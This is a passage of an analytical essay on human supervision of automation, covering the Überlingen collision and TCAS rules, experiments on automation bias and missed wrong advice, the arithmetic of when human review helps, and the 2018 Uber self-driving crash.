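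According to the BFU, the controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49, a minute before he did, to keep the required separation. Once he had repeated his order and seen the Tupolev descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to handling the Airbus. An audible conflict alarm had sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

By then he had almost no chance to discover that his order conflicted with TCAS. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, and his radar did not clearly show it until five seconds after that. His first order had taken nearly eight seconds to say, and TCAS allows pilots five seconds to react. Even if he had heard the report and started speaking instantly, neither aircraft would have changed its path much within the 13 seconds. The Tupolev's crew had more time and had heard both instructions, but they lacked a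 clear rule for choosing between them.

### What the manuals said

The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Its table of responses listed the climb as a "recommendation", but the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS resolution advisory. A pilot who had already begun a descent on a controller's order could find support in the manual for either continuing the descent or stopping it.

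The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that it mattered only when the controller was absent. Yet the guide also instructed pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with their clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority. The Boeing crew's airline manual was clearer because it prohibited any manoeuvre against an RA, and the crew had practised in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had attended a TCAS course without simulator training, and Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights.

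These documents drew on rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. ICAO warned against opposite manoeuvres, but in an annex mainly of technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots described TCAS as assistance and let them exercise "their best judgement and full authority". Its procedures for controllers prohibited them from changing an aircraft's path once the pilot had reported an RA. This rule only helped if the pilot had time to report the RA and the controller heard the report.

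In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. By the time of the Überlingen collision in July 2002, ICAO's rules still had not settled which of the two crews should follow in such a conflict.

### The rule since then

ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. According to a summary published by IATA, the airlines' international trade association, pilots must follow an RA promptly even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must notify the controller immediately. They return to their assigned level when TCAS announces "clear of conflict".

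The main exception is an RA that would endanger the aircraft. Terrain, stall and windshear warnings, for example, take priority over an RA. Seeing the other aircraft is not a general excuse for ignoring the RA, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered it. IATA adds that crews must follow company procedures, which may differ. That may be necessary in practice, but it allows the kind of disagreement between manuals that the BFU had criticised.

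Pilots still responded wrongly to some RAs after the rule was made clear. Learmount describes a later conflict in which a Boeing 767 pilot disregarded a "descend" RA and followed the controller while converging with an Airbus A319. In another, a pilot misunderstood "adjust vertical speed", which always means to reduce the rate of climb or descent. The other crew responded correctly, but the aircraft passed at the same height, 2.4 kilometres apart. A later version, TCAS 7.1, replaced that phrase with "level off" and improved the logic for reversing an RA.

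### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings to measure pilots' compliance with resolution advisories (RAs) for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the sample as 1,176 RAs over one year, each lasting more than eight seconds, which gave the pilot a chance to respond. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots followed only 38 per cent of the RAs and either did not follow or flew opposite to 58 per cent. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the RA, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly.

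*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), puts the share of opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent. FlightGlobal gives a figure of up to 22 per cent for plain "climb" and "descend" instructions, with compliance never above 30 per cent. About half of the pilots who received these instructions did not reach the required vertical rate.

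If two crews each complied 38 per cent of the time, independently of one another, both would comply in only

0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 14 per cent

of encounters. This does not mean that the other 86 per cent would nearly end in collision. A crew can fail the test by climbing too slowly, and one compliant crew is often enough if the other holds its course. EUROCONTROL itself acknowledged that its study was not well placed to show directly whether the incorrect responses had reduced safety.

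Pilots report better compliance than radar data show. In *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, respondents put the share of RAs not followed at 15 per cent and opposite responses at 6 per cent. Perhaps many pilots believe they complied when the radar shows otherwise. In 45 per cent of the cases where an RA was not followed, the reason was that the pilot had the other aircraft in sight.

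Measured compliance also depends on how strictly it is defined. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots in their experiment complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an RA's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

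Michalski and Drozdowski found that some aircraft fly through core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only. The crews of these aircraft will get no "climb" instruction to match another crew's "descend".

### Automatic execution and ACAS X

One remedy is to let the aircraft carry out the advice without any action by the pilot, as the Airbus A380 and A350 can. 50 Sky Shades reports that Airbus introduced this function partly because it feared pilots would react slowly or incorrectly. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of RAs in congested airspace.

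With automatic execution, binding advice becomes supervised automation, and the crew complies unless it intervenes. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic execution increased full compliance, but it greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance for a "crossing climb", in which the aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Pilots may have taken over because the manoeuvre looked wrong, though the published abstract gives no reason.

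An autopilot that follows RAs automatically might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew were switching off the autopilot's pitch control to follow Nielsen's order to descend when the RA to climb arrived, and an autopilot can't fly a climb with its pitch control off. The Boeing would have descended either way.

ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems developed under the FAA, changes how the advice itself is chosen. Engineers wrote TCAS's logic as a large set of rules and thresholds. For ACAS X they instead specify how aircraft are likely to move, how pilots are likely to respond, and how undesirable each outcome is. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the best action in every situation:

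expected cost of an action = its immediate cost + average cost of what may follow, assuming the best later choices.

Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 points and issuing an RA costs 100. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5 per cent without an RA and 0.1 per cent with one, staying silent costs 50 points and an RA costs 110, so ACAS X stays silent. If the chances are 4 and 0.5 per cent, silence costs 400 and an RA costs 150, so it issues the RA. The computer does these calculations in advance and stores the results in tables that the aircraft looks up in flight. (The real calculations include reversals and many more possible movements.)

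This can reduce unnecessary alerts, and designers can model pilots who respond slowly or disobey instead of assuming everyone responds as instructed. But a pilot has no short rule that explains why the system chose "climb" over "descend". She doesn't need one during the encounter because she has a duty to comply, so the people who approve the system have to examine the model and the costs on her behalf.

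### Who answered

The investigators interviewed Nielsen four times, and he answered their questions fully. On 24 February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, stabbed Nielsen to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich. A Swiss court convicted Kaloyev in 2005. In May 2004, after Nielsen's death, the BFU published its report, which gave a full account of the staffing, the missing alert and the contradictory rules.

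By law, the BFU doesn't assign blame or liability. It named two immediate causes: the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the RA. It also found systemic causes in Skyguide's management and in the rules of ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

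In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of eight accused Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person received a fine. In a separate case, a German court had ruled in 2006 that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, because it was legally responsible for air traffic control over its territory even though Skyguide provided the service.

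### Whether obedience protects the operator

Supporters of binding advice can argue that it is fairer to operators. A pilot with half a minute to act answers only for carrying out the instruction, while the people who designed and approved the system answer for the instruction itself. ICAO's procedures already took a similar approach in 2002. Once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an RA, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

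The Boeing's crew received the protection this argument implies, but only in the BFU's investigation, which found that they had reacted correctly by obeying the RA. Nielsen's case shows that a formal transfer of responsibility may give a controller little protection, since he never knew it had happened and was the easiest person to blame afterwards. The criminal trial moved accountability from the controller to managers who had tolerated a badly staffed control room, but those who had left the status of an RA unclear were not among the accused.

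The objection to requiring pilots to obey TCAS is that they can't override it when it is wrong, as can happen if another aircraft's transponder reports a false altitude. Obeying was also dangerous for the Boeing's crew, who followed an "increase descent" advisory that brought them closer to the Tupolev's height. But they had no good way to know this, so a right to refuse would hardly have helped them.

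Such a right can also lead pilots to reject good advice. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 RAs are wrong, and that pilots who are free to refuse would reject half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the good ones. They would avoid 5 bad manoeuvres but reject about 500 good ones. Freedom to refuse would make sense only if pilots could distinguish good RAs from wrong ones far better than that, or if wrongly refusing did much less harm than wrongly obeying. When the advice is coordinated between aircraft, refusing it can also endanger the people in the other aircraft, who have no say in the decision.

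These reasons for obedience don't apply everywhere. A local manager considering a reroute from the FAA's SMART tool has minutes rather than seconds to decide and may have information the software lacks, so requiring the manager to accept the reroute would remove a useful check. Even for TCAS, the exceptions cover cases where the pilot has a better reason to act differently, such as a warning of terrain below.

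When pilots must follow a system's advice, its designers and certifiers also have to correct errors quickly, because pilots are no longer free to work around them. The European Union did not require existing airliners to carry TCAS 7.1, which improved how the system reverses its advice, until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Until then, a crew without the update could still have had a duty to follow the older logic.

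## Experiments on whether operators catch wrong advice

Pilots must obey TCAS partly because they could seldom tell a wrong instruction from a right one in half a minute. Advisory tools and supervised autopilots instead rely on the person in charge to notice a mistake and refuse or reverse it. Accident reports are a poor test of whether operators do so, because nobody investigates the errors they caught. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong recommendations, count how many people follow them, and compare the results with those of people who do the same job without the machine.

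### A hundred events, twelve of them traps

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives the set-up and the scores.

Eighty students each sat at a simple flight simulator and used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a point on a map, and another when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

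The session contained 100 events. The aid gave no output on six of them, and on six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
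| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The students remembered the warning, and they relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the traps, not of the whole session. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the traps. The aid was therefore worth having as long as an error on a trap was less than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event. In a control room the ratio could easily be higher, since the events that software misses are often unusual ones for which nobody has prepared a response.

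*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes trials in which professional pilots made a similar mistake. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

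### Accountable for what?

In the simulator task, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission and commission errors. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, the same three researchers tested whether holding students accountable would reduce these errors. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have this benefit.

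This matters for how an operating company judges its staff. A dispatcher whose manager measures how quickly she clears recommendations is accountable, but the fastest way for her to score well is to accept every recommendation.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another experiment, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Frequent errors remind people to check an aid, though, and few companies would install one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

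The result with professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

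Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so asking them to explain their decisions to an experimenter probably adds little. Holding trained operators accountable for specific checks, such as comparing a switching proposal with the maintenance log, may work better, but only if they can see information from outside the machine.

### When the automation does more of the work

Onnasch and others pooled 18 experiments and concluded in 2014 that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people performing worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more stages of the work or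 gains more authority within a stage.

The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (always with better). The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over by hand after a failure. The contrast was sharper where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, for example from highlighting an overloaded line to naming the breaker to open. A person who still has to choose the action must first understand the situation, and she needs that understanding when the machine fails. Very few experiments support this sharper contrast. The meta-analysis also considered only whether each difference was statistically significant, so designers can't use it to estimate how much recovery performance would be lost.

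A recent experiment in simulated air traffic control supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the two aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only coloured pairs of aircraft that were at the same height on converging paths, and the students still had to judge each pair because some would have passed safely. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and the students who had been judging pairs resolved the missed ones faster.

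Students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. They resolved more when their trust in the automation was higher than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, responses were slower when trust rose. Given these mixed results, a supervisor could not sensibly use an operator's trust rating to predict whether she would catch the next failure.

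The strongest challenge comes from nuclear power, where Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope plant simulator. Software guided the crews through test procedures for the pressure relief system, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse than the others, and their awareness of the situation was better on the researchers' measure.

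Wickens and his co-authors reply that the valve had failed, not the software. Working software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the experiment could not show what happens when the software itself gives wrong guidance. This objection is convincing. They add that the experiment had only eight crews per condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' ratings suggested the trade-off. They accept that the trade-off's relevance to real control rooms remains open. A better experiment would not remove Jamieson and Skraaning's broader objection that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that results from a simple task therefore can't predict performance in a control room.

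### Students, cadets and trained operators

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. The analysis found no sign that the trade-off differed for experts, but three experiments are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

Evidence from other fields suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts do tasks that match their own work. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), seven studies tested experts on such tasks. Three found much weaker automation bias than the other studies, and four found none. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers earn more by finishing quickly. Experts usually care more about the answer, but a dispatcher handling three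 alarms at once also has a strong reason to be quick.

Students can replace professional operators in some experiments. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which describes work at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that student novices can help identify safety concerns related to workload. But spotting a wrong recommendation often depends on knowing how the plant should behave, so a student who misses a bad valve setting may lack the knowledge to catch it.

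*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment comparing 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what was warranted.

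Military training may explain the gap, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and didn't reproduce the boredom of a night shift or the danger of a real engagement. The result is a reason not to apply the 65 per cent from 1999 to trained people, but it doesn't give a replacement figure.

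*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which specialised military operators searched for undersea threats. They worked with and without an imperfect cueing aid while alert, but only with it while tired, because their training schedule left no room for more sessions. The researchers therefore relied on an earlier study to judge how tired operators perform without the aid.

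Short sessions are another limitation. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulated high-altitude air traffic sector in which participants had eight minutes of high automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight of high automation with malfunctions. This design can reveal strain during a malfunction, but it can't reproduce the months of reliable service after which a controller may stop checking. The recent experiments therefore don't show how often licensed controllers, grid dispatchers and plant operators would follow wrong AI advice at work.

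### Explanations, confidence scores and reminders

If operators miss errors because they cannot see the machine's reasons, designers could display those reasons. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this in three nuclear simulator experiments. Showing what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but no benefit appeared when it carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what AI agents do. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to such systems.

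*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which explanations helped people use automation more accurately to manage uncrewed vehicles. In the same research, showing how confident the automation was did not improve accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. Some earlier studies had found a benefit from graded warnings, but their participants were also doing another task. The researchers suggest that busy people may depend more on a confidence score because they have less time to verify the advice. If so, the score helps most when it replaces checking, and operators would then accept wrong advice that came with a high score.

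Telling people to check an aid's advice is the easiest remedy, but it has worked poorly. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka and colleagues tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions and another that it had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

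Out of six wrong instructions, students who could verify them followed 3.84 on average, those who had to verify them followed 3.31, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Only the last group's reduction was statistically reliable, and those students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The on-screen reminder had no effect. Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. The reminder couldn't help with these because it was attached to an instruction, and omission errors occur when the machine gives none.

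Adding a second person made no difference either. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch the displays while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The FAA's chain of SMART reviewers may likewise add less protection than expected, although those reviewers have less in common with each other than two students sharing a simulator.

### Making people think before they accept

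Other designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", give operators less choice about whether to think. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, mentions them among the interface changes meant to prompt more reflection about AI recommendations. In a 2021 online experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several of these designs with ordinary explanations. One had people make their own choice before seeing the AI's, and another made them wait for its recommendation. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest.

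In a control room, that dislike would be a problem on every shift. Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. It would suit TenneT's operators, who choose a plan the evening before and who, in the GridOptions user study, already looked for the congestion before asking for alternatives. A dispatcher whose line will trip in five minutes may not have time for it. The West Point experiment also had people decide first, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

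Many systems ask for a written reason only when the operator rejects a recommendation. This makes accepting easier, which could increase the deference the operating company wants to prevent. Asking for a reason in both cases would be fairer but slower. The company could limit the extra work by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse.

Letting people experience an aid's failures in training seems more promising than describing those failures to them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small, and checking more doesn't guarantee catching every error. It is also unclear how long the effect would last once operators returned to an aid that was nearly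 always right.

### Rejecting advice that was right

All of these remedies make people more suspicious, which is useful only if they don't also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting an algorithm's advice can do as much harm as relying on it too much. Their example is the warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

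In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. One of the four groups had an AI system that suggested procedures, alongside the ordinary on-screen procedures. Many in this group also neglected the AI and used the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly, and by then they also had the least time to check its suggestions.

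A few participants tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped following the AI. Several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, so distrust was only part of the problem. Training people to trust the system more would not make them notice suggestions, but a better screen might.

### When review lowers the number of errors

An operator who reviews advice can remove errors by rejecting wrong recommendations and add errors by rejecting right ones. Let the AI be right with probability p. The operator rejects wrong advice with probability h and right advice with probability f. Suppose for now that a rejection turns a wrong action into a right one and a right action into a wrong one. The error rates are

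without review: 1 − p

with review: (1 − p)(1 − h) + pf

The first term with review is wrong advice that she accepts, and the second is right advice that she rejects. Review lowers the total only if

(1 − p)h > pf, or f < h(1 − p) ÷ p.

Take 10,000 recommendations with p = 0.98 and h = 0.5. The AI is wrong 200 times, and the operator catches 100 of those errors. If she also rejects 1 per cent of the 9,800 right recommendations, she adds 98 errors, and the total falls from 200 to 198. If she rejects 3 per cent, she adds 294, and the total rises to 394. The limit is about 1.02 per cent, and it gets stricter as the AI improves:

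| AI is right | Highest f at which review still helps (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 98% | 1.02% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

The last row uses the same assumed accuracy as the earlier example, in which pilots were free to refuse TCAS instructions and rejected 5 per cent of the good ones, a hundred times the limit.

In practice h probably falls as p rises. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot. In the ship-steering experiments of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the researchers made the advice wrong more often in difficult encounters because they thought real automation would plausibly behave that way. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at p = 0.98, the limit on f drops from 1.02 to 0.41 per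 cent.

The assumption about rejections is also too simple for a power grid, where there are many possible actions. A dispatcher who refuses to open the wrong breaker may open another wrong one. She may also refuse a good plan and choose another that works just as well. If a rejection of wrong advice leads to a good action with probability r, and a rejection of right advice does so with probability s, the condition becomes

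(1 − p)hr > pf(1 − s).

With r = 0.6, s = 0.8, and p and h unchanged, the limit on f rises to about 3.1 per cent. This favours tools like GridOptions that list several workable plans.

Errors also differ in cost. Let W be the loss from carrying out a wrong action and R the loss from rejecting a right one. In the simple version, review now pays if

(1 − p)hW > pfR.

The limit on f, the share of right recommendations the operator rejects, is multiplied by W ÷ R, where W is the harm from following a wrong recommendation and R is the harm from rejecting a right one. On a power grid, a wrong switching action could black out a town, while rejecting a right one only means paying power stations to change their output. If the blackout costs 20 times as much, the operator can reject up to about 20 per cent of right recommendations and still do more good than harm. With a collision warning, wrongly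 refusing might do five times as much harm as wrongly obeying, in which case she can reject only about 0.2 per cent. An operating company that wants to justify a human reviewer therefore needs to estimate W, R and the cost of the reviewer's time.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on combining people with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with that better performer, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions. They also did worse where the AI alone had outperformed people, but improved on the better performer where that was the person. Adding a person to an accurate system therefore doesn't automatically make it more accurate. Most of these experiments measured average performance and not rare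 disasters, so they aren't evidence that a plant should remove its operator.

### What a 95 per cent acceptance rate can hide

The overall acceptance rate combines all three probabilities:

acceptance rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h).

Very different values can produce the same result. In each of these invented control rooms, operators accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Errors after review |
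|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B | 200 | 30 | 20 | 190 |
| Room C | 10 | 1 | 49 | 58 |

Operators in room A catch every error. Those in room B accept 85 per cent of the wrong advice, the deference that people worry about. In room C the AI is excellent, but the operators make the result almost six times worse by rejecting good advice. The three rooms would look the same to a manager who saw only the acceptance rate, and a target of 95 per cent would reward them equally.

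The rate may also be wrong. In the formaldehyde plant, participants had to click a button to acknowledge each AI suggestion, and they often overlooked the button. A log that treated a missing click as a rejection would have counted some advice that participants followed as rejected.

To tell whether operators accept recommendations because they are good or because they defer to the AI, the company also has to judge the rejected recommendations, even though it never saw what would have happened if operators had followed them. Estimating h to within ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires about 96 wrong recommendations. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the company has to judge about 4,800 recommendations to find them. At the same error rate, the 180 reroutes that the FAA reported for SMART would include about four wrong ones.

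Planting known errors in simulator sessions is a faster way to collect wrong recommendations, and it puts nobody at risk. But operators in a simulator expect trouble, so they will probably catch more errors there than on an ordinary shift. A company should treat the simulator catch rate as an upper estimate of h and compare it with the errors it can confirm from real shifts.

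## The Uber and Tesla crashes: who answered when no one overrode in time

Two car crashes in the United States show what can follow when an operator misses a real hazard rather than an error planted in an experiment. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction while its driver was reaching for his phone, and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. Both cars were operating automatically under human supervision, and either person could have braked at any moment. After the Uber crash, the operator pleaded guilty to a crime and prosecutors did not charge the company. After the Tesla crash, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

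### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The times below are from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

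| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects Herzberg; classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classes her as "other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
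| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Turns the wheel, which switches the system off |
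| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

Software needs at least two positions to work out where an object is heading. Each time Uber's system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. So the system tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

Uber designed the system to delay braking for one second if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 61 feet during that second.

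When the delay ended, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Its braking was limited to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Even without the delay, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, and only 1.2 seconds remained. If it could have braked at 0.71 g immediately, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph instead of 39 mph.

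### The intervention time

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from the spot. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg earlier, because drivers in a bend don't usually scan outside their own lane. At 44 mph the car covered 64.5 feet a second. On that road it could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared, so its stopping distance was

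64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.

That left an intervention time of

(243 − 70) ÷ 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds

in which to start braking. The NTSB's own figure is a stricter 1.9 seconds. It appears to come from subtracting the whole braking time, about two seconds, from the 3.9 seconds. This leaves a margin, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed.

Vasquez's own reactions give a rough idea of how long an override takes. She looked up about one second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so she took about 1.7 seconds. The recordings don't show how she used that time, but it might divide as follows:

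0.5 (detection) + 0.5 (diagnosis) + 0.3 (decision) + 0.4 (action) = 1.7 seconds

If the operator had started reacting when the car left the bend, it would have travelled 110 feet before she braked and another 70 feet while braking, and would have stopped about 63 feet short of Herzberg. When she did look up, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and needed about 66 feet to stop. Braking instantly at that point would have reduced the force of the impact but probably not prevented it. The alarm sounded when the car was about 12 feet away.

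Someone supervising a car can also take longer to react than someone driving it. Uber expected operators to take over in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An attentive operator who saw Herzberg might therefore have waited a moment to see whether the car would slow down by itself. Waiting one second would have raised the total to 2.7 seconds and used up the whole margin. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact seems right, but that operator would have had less margin than an ordinary driver.

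The calculation also depends on when Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. The dashboard video makes the road look darker than it was. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. If the road had been that dark, the intervention time would have been less than a second, and hardly anyone could have stopped. When police drove the same car towards an officer in similar clothes at the same hour, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The driver was going slowly and expecting someone, so the test shows what was visible, not what a person would notice at 44 mph. Still, investigators who relied on the video alone would have judged Vasquez too leniently.

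### What Uber had taken away

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not interacted with it. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but company records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

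The board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber knew that some operators used their phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody appears to have reviewed any video of Vasquez, who had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode.

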